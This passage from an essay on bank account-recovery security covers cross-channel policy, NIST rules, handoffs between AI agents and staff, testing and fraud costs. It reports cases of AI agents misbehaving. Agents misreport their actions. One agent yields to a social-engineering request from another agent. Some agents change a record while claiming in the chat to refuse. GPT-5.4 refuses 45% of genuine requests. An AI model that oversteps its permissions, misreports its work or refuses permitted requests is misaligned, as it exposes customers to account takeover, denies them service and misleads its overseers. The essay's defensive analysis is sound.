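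The waiting periods give the real owner time to object. While a request to replace the recovery email is pending, the old address keeps working and the new one can't receive recovery codes. Larch sends notices to every address on file, and anyone who receives one can cancel the change. The notice should not let them approve it, because a thief could phone Ruth after a genuine notice, pose as the bank and talk her into pressing "approve". According to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *From simple scams to sophisticated multichannel attacks*, criminals follow up their messages with "verification" calls from spoofed numbers and send texts that imitate security alerts.

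Someone with access to Ruth's mailbox could still wait 14 days, add a passkey, and then use that passkey as full proof to replace the recovery email. To prevent this, Larch has to keep track of what proof was used to add each passkey. NIST requires organizations to record when a customer adds a new means of login and recommends recording details of the device. Larch could add the proof to that record, and count a passkey added with one proof as only one proof for the next 30 days.

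The engine also counts failed attempts per account, not per channel. Suppose 2% of attempts succeed, independently of each other. If each of six channels allowed five attempts, an attacker would get 30, with a 45% chance that at least one succeeded. With five attempts in total, the chance is about 10%. An attacker could use up Ruth's attempts to lock her out, so the limit should block only passwords and codes, leaving the passkey and the branch available. Counting per account doesn't stop someone who tries one guess on each of 100,000 accounts, so the bank also needs limits on addresses and devices.

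### NIST's rules for account recovery

Ruth has left her phone on a train, so she can't use her passkey. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set out what an organization should ask for instead. NIST wrote them for people who use government information systems, so they don't bind a private bank, but Larch can use them as a model.

The rules depend on how strongly the account normally checks logins. For an account with two-factor login, which NIST calls authentication assurance level 2, the customer must do one of three things:

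- Enter two recovery codes obtained by different methods (saved earlier, sent to an address on file, or sent to a trusted contact).
- Enter one recovery code and also use one means of login that still works, such as a password.
- Repeat the identity check from when the account was opened.

Ruth qualifies if she has a saved code and can also receive a code by email. A code by email and a code by text message would not be enough, because both are sent to an address on file, so they count as one method. If the bank has never checked a customer's identity, a single recovery code is enough.

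The rules are usually the same for the highest level, which requires a key that nobody can copy off the device. The exception is that customers who originally proved their identity in person at the strictest level must match the fingerprint, face or other biometric sample collected then.

NIST allows a code sent by text or voice call to last at most 10 minutes, one sent by email 24 hours, and one sent by post 21 days within the contiguous United States or 30 days elsewhere. It also requires limits on the number of guesses.

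The rules are less clear about recovery by a member of staff. One passage lets organizations add their own method, such as talking to an employee, if they document it and base it on a risk analysis. But the requirement for two-factor accounts lists only the three options above. On a strict reading, an employee can carry out one of those options but can't replace it with a conversation, so Larch's 14-day route for customers with only one proof would not comply. On a looser reading, the bank would have to explain in writing why 14 days of warnings make up for the missing proof.

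NIST also requires organizations to send a recovery notice to all of the customer's notification addresses except postal ones. If the only non-postal address is the one that received the recovery code, the organization must also send a letter, because a thief who controls the customer's email account would otherwise receive both the code and the warning.

Blocking requires less proof than restoring, as in Larch's table. A customer who reports a lost device needs only one means of login, and organizations can choose to act after checking only a contact address. NIST allows this because leaving a stolen device active usually does more harm than blocking one by mistake.

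### Why different proofs can count as equal

Larch can compare a passport check with a pair of codes by what an attacker would gain or lose per attempt, since no test puts the two on the same scale. Suppose one online attempt in 1,000 gets past the two codes, each attempt costs 50 cents, and the account is worth $500 to the thief. The average gain before costs is 50 cents, so the thief breaks even. In a branch, suppose a forged passport works 8 times in 100 but each visit costs $200. The average gain is then $40, so the thief loses $160 per visit. The branch check discourages this thief more, even though it fails 80 times as often.

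IDPro, an association of identity professionals, considers several very different account recovery designs and concludes that each may be right, depending on the threats an organization faces. On Reddit, one of its examples, a user who loses their password, devices and backup codes loses the account permanently. That may be acceptable for a discussion site, but it would hardly be acceptable for a bank.

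Proofs that protect one account equally well may not do so for another. If Ruth's account were worth $50,000 to the thief, a branch visit would net $3,800 on average and an online attempt $49.50. A thief willing to appear in person would then prefer the branch, so Larch should ask for more than a passport there.

The two proofs in a combination also have to be independent. If Larch let customers reset a password by email, anyone with access to a customer's mailbox could get both a password and an emailed code.

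### Passing a case between AI and staff

When the chat agent can't finish Ruth's request, it passes the case to an employee, usually with a short summary. If the summary says "customer already verified", the employee may skip the check, and an impostor then has to fool only the agent. Likewise, the agent may skip its own check if an employee tells it that a caller is genuine.

The summary is a poor basis for the decision because the model wrote it from a conversation half supplied by the impostor. Agents also sometimes misreport what they have done, as He and colleagues found. Even an accurate summary may leave out what the identity check was for. A customer who answered enough questions to learn the branch's holiday opening hours has not proved enough to replace a recovery email.

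In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) tested how reminding an AI agent of an earlier agreement affects its behavior. An agent running on a small model, Qwen3-4B, had permission for limited work on fictional briefing documents. It agreed to help a second agent, which later asked for something outside that permission. The first agent tried to carry out the unauthorized action in 43.3% of cases when the second agent simply made the request, and in 96.7% when the second agent added that the first had already agreed to help. The agreement and the permissions were the same in both versions.

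The study tested one small model on two invented tasks, so the figures may not carry over to a bank's agent. But Boots's distinction is useful for handoffs. Who is asking, what evidence supports the request, and whether the action is permitted are separate questions, and a true answer to one doesn't settle the others. Boots also notes that a permission check outside the model can stop an action even after the model has tried to take it.

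At Larch, the case file should therefore carry the requested action, any failed attempts, the engine's last decision, and each proof with the time it was checked and the system that checked it. The employee can read the summary to understand Ruth's problem, but the engine doesn't use it. Proofs should also expire. If the engine accepted an emailed code at 10:04, the employee might rely on it at 10:10 but not the next morning.

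The bank also has to know that it's still dealing with the same person. A live transfer from the chat to a phone call keeps the same person on the line, at least if Larch places the call from within the chat. If someone phones an hour later and quotes the case number, that proves only that they know the number. NIST has a comparable rule for login sessions, which may count as weaker than the login that started them but never as stronger. A handoff can follow the same rule, so that a case's proof of identity may weaken but can't get stronger.

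Requests from other companies' software need the same care. NIST says that a token like the one Ruth's budgeting service holds doesn't show that the customer is present, since it may stay valid long after they log out. A signed request from Meta's agent identifies Meta, not Ruth. In both cases, the engine can ask Ruth to approve the email change in Larch's app with her passkey.

### Exceptions

Any bank will get requests that its rules handle badly. Each exception it makes for them creates a new route to the same customer record, and an attacker can ask for that exception.

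Manager overrides are the most common. If a manager can approve what the engine refused, the impostor will ask to speak to a manager, and the manager's screen becomes a channel with its own, looser policy. Larch can make the override an action in the policy that needs approval from two people in different roles, which XACML supports, and applies to one change on one account. The override could replace a missing proof but not the notice or the waiting period, so Ruth could still object if both approvers were wrong. Larch should also limit how many overrides each manager can grant in a week, because managers who grant dozens are probably no longer checking them.

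During an outage, staff are tempted to fall back on whatever works. When Clorox's verification tool was down, its procedure relied on a manager's name and a username. An attacker who knows of such a fallback has a reason to cause an outage. During a failure, Larch can still freeze accounts and queue other requests until the engine returns. An honest customer may wait several hours, which is unpleasant if they are stranded abroad without money. Instead of changing their login, the bank could give them a small amount of emergency cash against a passport, which would limit the loss from a mistake to that cash.

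When a contractor runs the help desk, its workers often use tools the bank neither designed nor monitors. The contractor should be able to send requests to Larch's engine but not change records directly. For a similar case, in which one organization's employees need data held by another, NIST's zero trust architecture suggests linking the two identity systems so that each worker logs in as a named person and reaches only what the task requires. Larch would then see which worker sent each request, and a worker who ignored the written procedure still couldn't reset anything without an approval.

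Very important customers create a gap because banks dislike inconveniencing them. A wealthy client may have a personal banker who recognises their voice and changes things on request. These accounts are also worth an attacker's effort. If a fraudster spends $1,000 preparing a call and fools the banker 8% of the time, a $50,000 account yields an average of $3,000 per call after costs. Larch can give such customers faster service, such as a banker who brings the identity check to their office, but it should not ask them for less proof. If a client's assistant handles their affairs, the bank can register the assistant as a separate person with limited rights instead of ignoring the assistant's use of the client's password.

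### What the channels tell customers

A policy engine controls what the bank does but not what its staff and software say. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer who had relied on its chatbot's incorrect description of the bereavement fare policy.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. While looking for a flight from Vancouver, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page on the same website, which said the airline would not consider requests made after travel.

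Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for a refund within the 90 days. Staff refused, although one admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

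Business Law Today notes that the airline case was not decided by a court, but calls it a helpful reminder that companies remain liable for what their AI tools do. The case was about careless wording, and nobody tried to deceive the airline. It is still relevant to fraud because contradictory answers teach honest customers to try other channels until they get the answer they want, so an impostor who does the same looks like an ordinary customer.

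A policy engine alone would not have helped Air Canada. It would have applied the rule on the web page and refused the refund, and the airline would still have owed Moffatt the money. Each channel needs to base its explanations on the same rules as its decisions. If Ruth asks the chat agent how to replace her recovery email, the agent can get the list of accepted proofs from the engine and repeat it instead of composing an answer from its instructions. Phone staff would see the same list on their screens. When a caller says the chat agent promised an exception, staff can look up the engine's reply in the case file.

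### A shared engine can fail everywhere at once

If one service makes every decision, one mistake can affect every channel. Google's cloud services failed this way on 12 June 2025. Willison (2025) quotes Google's incident report, which traces the outage to Service Control, a system that checks usage limits and policies. A new policy contained blank fields, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. The software couldn't handle the blanks and crashed in every region. Google had released the faulty code one region at a time, but no policy had triggered the fault then. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Google said a feature flag, a switch that turns new code on gradually, would have exposed the problem in testing.

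Larch could have an outage like this, and so could an engine with a rule that wrongly allows something. But separate policies don't isolate mistakes when all the channels write to one record. Suppose each of six channels has a 5% chance per year of a fault that lets strangers change email addresses. If the faults are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one channel has such a fault, and one is enough to expose every customer. A single engine with the same 5% chance has about a fifth of that risk, although the tools around it can still have faults.

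Separate channels handle outages better. If Larch's website fails today, customers can phone, whereas a failed engine stops account changes everywhere. NIST recommends running copies of the engine in several places, but copies don't help if they all receive the same bad policy at once, as happened in the Google outage. Larch should therefore introduce new rules gradually, as it would new software.

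The bank must also decide what happens when the engine can't answer. After the outage, Google planned to make its check "fail open", meaning that requests go through if the check breaks, according to the copy of its report on Ventrata's status page. This makes sense for usage limits, since the worst result is some unbilled or excess use. But a new recovery email could let someone steal the account, so the tool should refuse the change when the engine can't answer. Sankar and colleagues go further and treat missing or damaged information as an error that blocks the action, even when the rest of the policy would allow it.

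A safeguard outside the engine can limit the damage from a wrong rule. The tool that changes email addresses could stop after 50 changes in an hour, even if it receives more approvals, until an employee has looked at them. Larch also has to protect the engine from its own administrators, who could add a rule for a friend or make a mistake. NIST wants every change to the engine's configuration logged and open to audit, and the bank could require a second person to approve each one.

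### Judgement that rules leave out

The other objection is that rules can't capture everything a good employee notices. A caller may sound frightened, as if someone were standing next to them, or a widower may need access to a joint account but not know which documents to send. The experiment by Sankar and colleagues gives this objection some support. A language model reviewed the agents' conversations and found a breach of the company's written policy in 9.7% of those without the engine and 6.5% of those with the engine and its explanations. The remaining breaches may involve parts of the policy that nobody had turned into rules, though the reviewing model could also have been mistaken.

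Larch can let judgement make a decision stricter but not looser. An employee who suspects something could press a button that adds a waiting period or freezes the account, and under deny-overrides no other rule can cancel it. An impostor who charms the employee then avoids only that extra restriction. *Sapien* (2026) uses a similar division for AI agents. Its policies consist mostly of exact rules about the order of tool calls, but a rule can send a narrow, plain-language question to a separate model. At Larch, the question might be whether the customer has mentioned being under pressure. An attacker can influence that answer too, so a "no" should not replace a proof.

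Leniency is harder, because the widower needs someone to accept less than the usual proof. The override, with its two approvals, waiting period and notices, is meant for such cases. It will be slow, and some honest people will give up. Staff who can no longer make exceptions on the spot may also resent the change, sometimes with reason.

Turning a policy into rules can also make it stricter by accident. Sankar and colleagues included two rules that went beyond the written policies, and these alone accounted for 164 of the calls their engine stopped. *PolicyGuide* instructs the model that unlocks its tools to apply exactly the conditions in the policy. Larch's staff need a way to report when the engine refuses something the bank never meant to forbid. Otherwise they will find a way around the engine, and that workaround will become a seventh channel.

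## Testing for gaps and counting the cost of closing them

Larch Bank can check whether its channels apply the same policy with a paired test, in which testers working with the bank's permission make the same request, with the same proofs, through every channel and compare the outcomes. They might ask each channel to replace the recovery email on a test account while offering only a birthday, an address and a recent payment. Under Larch's policy, every channel should ask for more proof.

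The test accounts belong to the bank or to volunteers, so a successful attempt harms no customer. If a contractor runs the phone line, the contractor has to agree to the tests as well. Testers should judge the result by the customer record instead of the reply, because some of the AI agents that Chen and colleagues attacked made the change and then refused the request in the conversation. They should also note any information they obtained, such as the address on file, and whether the account owner received a notice.

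When fixed rules decide, one attempt per combination of action, level of proof and channel is usually enough, because the software will treat the same request the same way next time. Larch's policy table has four actions and three levels of proof, so covering six channels takes 72 attempts, few enough to repeat after every software release. When an employee or a language model decides, the same request can fail once and succeed later, so testers have to estimate a success rate, which takes many more attempts.

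### How many attempts a test needs

In the earlier example, impostors succeeded in 8% of calls to the phone line and 2% of chats with the AI agent. With 50 attempts on each, testers would expect four successes by phone and one by chat, a gap that chance could easily produce. A standard formula gives the number of attempts needed per channel:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

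Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference between equally strict channels to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (its power). For 8% and 2%, n is about 200. Smaller differences need many more attempts, and telling 2% from 1% takes about 2,300 per channel.

Using the same scripts in both channels can reduce the number of scripts needed. If every script that fooled the agent also fooled the phone staff, about 130 would be enough, because only scripts with different outcomes help show a difference between the channels.

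Even if 300 test attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be close to 1%, since a channel with that rate would withstand 300 independent attempts about one time in 20. A 1% rate would make attacks on the phone line unprofitable, because an attacker there needs 3% to break even. The chat agent's break-even rate is 0.1%, so at 1% an attacker would still net $4.50 per chat, or $900 an hour at 200 chats an hour.

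The number of failed attempts needed to rule out a given success rate is roughly three divided by that rate. Larch would need about 100 failed calls to show that the phone line is below its break-even point, and about 3,000 failed chats to show the same for the agent. If attackers could automate their calls at $1 each, Larch would need about 1,500 failed calls. The agent needs the most attempts but is also the easiest to test, because software can run thousands of chats overnight, while 200 calls of 15 minutes each take up 50 hours of employees' time.

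Such testing assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble real attacks. Testers learn little about other employees from two hundred calls that reach the same five. Testers also measure how well their own stories work, and attackers who keep refining theirs may do better.

A separate test should show whether the channels share information. Testers fail the check in the chat window, then phone about the same account to see whether the employee's screen shows the earlier failure. For the other tests, they need a new account each time, or the result in the first channel will affect the result in the second.

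### Whether a fix removed fraud or moved it

Paired tests can find a gap but can't show what attackers did after the bank closed it. *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, which uses a policing experiment in Minneapolis as its example, argues that conventional evaluations are weak at detecting displacement, partly because researchers design them to measure the main effect. Larch should therefore decide what to count before it changes anything.

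Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced a simple measure called the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). It is meant for cases where researchers lack long runs of data from before and after a change. The formula appears in Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, which applies it to neighbourhoods around five public housing sites during redevelopment:

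WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

For Larch, A is the number of fraud cases in the channel it made stricter, B the number in a channel attackers might switch to, and C the number in a comparison channel that the change shouldn't affect. The subscripts 0 and 1 stand for before and after the change. The numerator measures the change in the alternative channel relative to the comparison, and the denominator does the same for the stricter channel.

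Suppose Larch tightens its chat agent and cases there fall from 100 to 60, while cases on the phone line rise from 50 to 65 and the comparison channel stays at 1,000. As a ratio to the comparison channel, phone cases change by 0.065 − 0.050 = 0.015 and chat cases by 0.060 − 0.100 = −0.040. Dividing the first change by the second gives −0.375. If attackers moving from chat caused the rise in phone cases, those 15 extra cases offset over a third of the 40-case drop in chat.

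A negative quotient indicates displacement, and one below −1 means that fraud rose more in the alternative channel than it fell in the stricter one. A positive quotient indicates diffusion of benefits, with fraud falling in both channels. The table shows that the result depends heavily on the comparison channel, even when the changes in chat and phone cases are the same.

| Comparison cases, before and after | WDQ | Interpretation |
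|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,000 | −0.375 | Phone fraud rose by less than chat fraud fell |
| 1,000 and 800 | −1.25 | Phone fraud rose by more than chat fraud fell, relative to a general decline |
| 1,000 and 1,300 | 0 | Phone fraud only kept pace with a general rise |

The comparison channel must also be one that displaced attackers are unlikely to use. If some of them moved there, its cases would rise and make the increase on the phone line look smaller. Larch should check that the denominator is negative before interpreting the quotient. If fraud rose on both chat and the phone line relative to the comparison channel, the quotient would be positive even though the fix had failed.

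Cahill warns that the quotient is descriptive and shows whether displacement may be present, not its absolute size. The small case counts are another problem. If they vary as random events do, the true change on the phone line could be anything from a fall of about 6 to a rise of about 36. Even if the fall of 40 in chat cases is exact, the quotient could then be anywhere from about +0.15 to −0.9. Larch would need several periods of data, or much larger counts, to be confident that attackers had moved.

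Cahill's results also show the value of repeating the calculation. In Washington, D.C., the quotients for different areas and periods consistently pointed to diffusion of benefits. In Milwaukee they were mixed, and the reduction in crime grew with time. Cahill calculated separate quotients for areas within 1,000 feet of each site and areas 1,000 to 2,000 feet away. Larch could likewise calculate separate quotients for the phone line, which accepts the same stolen facts as the chat agent, and for branches, where an impostor needs a forged document.

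To do any of this, Larch needs one case record that follows a fraud across channels, and the same labels everywhere. For each attempt, the record should hold:

- the action requested, the account and the time;
- the channel, and any earlier attempts on the account in other channels;
- the proofs offered and the decision;
- whether the bank later confirmed the request as fraudulent or genuine;
- for successful frauds, both the channel where the attacker got in and the one where the money left.

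The bank must also record failed attempts, since a fall in successful frauds could mean that attackers left or that they're still trying but failing. It also needs to count genuine requests in each channel, because customers change their habits, as British bank customers did when they moved from websites to apps. Even complete records won't show whether attackers moved to another bank, so Larch would have to compare its figures with other banks'.

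### What stricter checks cost genuine customers

Stricter checks turn away some honest customers, who don't appear in fraud reports. Some fail because they forget their answers. In a 2009 study by Schechter and colleagues, participants forgot 20% of their own security answers within six months. The measured effect on legitimate use varies widely. GPT-5.4 refused 45% of genuine requests, while completed tasks fell by less than 2 percentage points when the policy engine of Sankar and colleagues explained its refusals.

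Even a low rate of wrong refusals can be expensive, because honest customers far outnumber impostors. If four of 10,000 recovery requests come from impostors, and each takeover costs Larch and the customer $5,000, a check that stops all four saves $20,000. If each wrong refusal costs $20 in time and extra calls, wrongly refusing 1% of genuine customers costs about $2,000, and the check breaks even at 10%. At GPT-5.4's refusal rate, wrong refusals would cost about $90,000.

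The $20 cost of a refusal assumes that refused customers eventually get in another way. If one in 100 permanently lost something worth $2,000 to them, the average cost would double to $40 and the break-even rate would fall to 5%. On the other hand, the saving includes only the impostors who try while the check is in place. Far more would presumably try if Larch removed it, so the bank shouldn't drop a check just because it rarely catches anyone.

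Longer calls are a smaller burden, but they affect everybody. One extra minute on each of 10,000 calls takes about 167 hours of employees' time. If only 5% of callers ask for a high-risk action and Larch limits the extra minute to them, the total falls to about 8 hours.

Limits on failed attempts affect some customers much more than others. A customer who mistypes a password one time in 10 has a one in 100,000 chance of failing five times in a row. Someone who has forgotten the password will fail every time, so raising the limit from five to 10 would only delay the lockout.

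The average can also hide a group that fails far more often. If Larch's voice check rejects half of the 1% of callers who have a speech impairment and 1.5% of other callers, the overall rejection rate is about 2%, which looks acceptable. Customers without a smartphone can't use the app's passkey, and a customer whose passport has expired may fail the branch check. Larch should measure refusals separately for groups like these and offer each at least one route to full proof.

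The preamble to Spain's new customer service law, *Ley 10/2025* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025), explains why one alternative may not be enough. Many Spanish municipalities have no bank branch, and older people, people on low incomes and residents of small towns tend to have weaker digital skills. A customer in such a town may have trouble with the app and also live far from a branch.

Larch can estimate how many honest people it refuses by adding genuine requests with valid proofs to its paired tests. It can also count the customers in its case records whom it refused and who later gave full proof. This count will be too low because some people give up.

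### Why the human channel usually has to stay open

Even if staff are easier to deceive than software, many companies can't close their phone lines, because lawmakers have begun to guarantee customers access to a person.

Spain's law covers basic services such as energy, water, transport and post, whatever the company's size. It also covers other consumer businesses that have at least 250 employees, more than €50 million in turnover or a balance sheet above €43 million. Covered companies may not rely on automated answering alone. A customer who phones or writes electronically must be able to ask for a person from the main menu at any point. Companies must answer 95% of these requests within three minutes on average, and can't hang up on customers because the wait is long. The law took effect on 28 December 2025 and gives companies 12 months to comply (KPMG, 2026).

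Banks mainly follow separate financial rules, which the same law amended. Those rules also require a human operator wherever a bank offers customer service by phone or electronically, but the bank only has to answer calls as soon as its staff and technology allow. Unlike other companies, banks can't accept formal complaints by phone.

California's governor signed a similar law in September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When a customer asks for a person, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or give them an appointment within one business day. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first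 violation and $10,000 for later ones.

The main argument for the bill was customers' frustration with automated service. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609* (2026) cites a survey in which 81% of 594 consumers said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. The California Bankers Association was among the opponents. An earlier version, which the California Legislature's *AB 1609* summarises, made an exception where pressure on employees to meet strict deadlines might increase fraud or unauthorised access, but the final law does not.

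Other US proposals would also give customers a way to reach a person. Two senators introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025 (GovInfo, *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, 2025). The National Law Review reports that it would let customers who reach an AI system ask for a person located in the US. In June 2026, the California committee described federal efforts as unsuccessful so far. New York City has proposed rules that would require a simple way to reach a human representative (Davy, *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law*, 2026).

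These laws give customers a right to reach a person, but they don't appear to require that the person can change an account without proof. Larch can connect Ruth Hale to an employee within 15 minutes and still make her wait 72 hours for a new recovery email. The employee can explain the rule and help her find acceptable proof. California's appointment option could improve security, because the bank could call the number on file at the agreed time, but this wouldn't help Ruth while her phone is on a train.

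Deadlines can still weaken a check, because an employee with people waiting has a reason to skip a step. California's abandoned exception concerned this problem. An attacker who floods a phone line with automated calls also forces the company to hire more staff, shorten calls or miss its target. A separate Spanish law on public offices (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025) instead provides for telephone service only as far as security criteria allow.

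Accessibility duties also keep channels open. Under Spain's general rules, companies must supplement the phone line for deaf customers with text messaging, sign-language video or something similar, and give older and disabled customers priority on the phone. The law presumes a customer is vulnerable if they declare that they are. This is a sensible rule for deciding whom to help, since requiring proof of a disability would itself be a barrier. But an impostor can make the same declaration, so it should entitle the caller to more time and support but not to a weaker identity check.

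### Keeping channels unequal on purpose

An organization can apply one policy to every channel and still limit some actions to certain channels. Larch could let customers freeze an account, ask about opening hours or report a lost card through any channel, but allow changes to the recovery email only in the app and at branches. It could also limit some actions to a single channel, such as adding a trusted contact at a branch.

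The simplest argument for limiting each action to certain channels is that attackers have fewer routes to choose from. If the phone line has no tool for changing an email address, nobody can talk an employee into using it. Larch then needs to test the rule in fewer places, and a request in the wrong channel becomes a useful warning, though most such requests will come from confused customers. A bank can also send each action to the channel that collects the right evidence most reliably. For a rare and dangerous action, the slowness of a branch may be more valuable than a low error rate, and the delay matters little to customers who need the action once in 10 years.

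The argument against limiting a request to the best channel is strongest for account recovery, because the customers who need it have usually lost access to that channel. If only the app could replace a passkey, Ruth couldn't replace hers after losing her phone. A branch-only rule would exclude people who live far from a branch or can't travel. When these customers complain, staff will ask for exceptions, and a poorly controlled exception would restore the weak route that Larch had removed.

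Relying on one channel also makes an outage there more serious. Limits may also push criminals to deceive customers instead of the bank. A criminal who can't change Ruth's email by phone may call Ruth, pose as the bank and persuade her to make the change in the app. Payment data suggest this is a real concern, since scams that deceive the payer made up a growing share of European bank transfer fraud after strong authentication came in.

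The law may also limit rules that restrict a request to a single channel. Spain's general rules require companies to accept queries, complaints and reports of problems through the channel where the customer signed up, as well as by post, by phone and through at least one electronic channel. A company could probably take a request by phone and ask the customer to finish it elsewhere, because it must accept and resolve the request but doesn't have to complete every step in the same call. But if the customer has to finish at a branch 50 miles away, being able to phone helps them little.

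Restricting an action makes most sense when it is rare, dangerous and easy to postpone, and when every customer can reach at least one channel that offers it. Changing a recovery email at Larch meets the first three conditions, but Ruth may need the change urgently if someone has taken over her old mailbox. The bank could take her request through any channel, freeze the account at once, and finish the change in the app, at a branch or through a home visit.

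Larch could also let customers choose their own restrictions. Ruth might tell the bank never to change her email by phone, accepting that she would have to visit a branch if she lost her passkey. Removing that restriction would itself be a high-risk action, so the bank would have to demand full proof for it in every channel.
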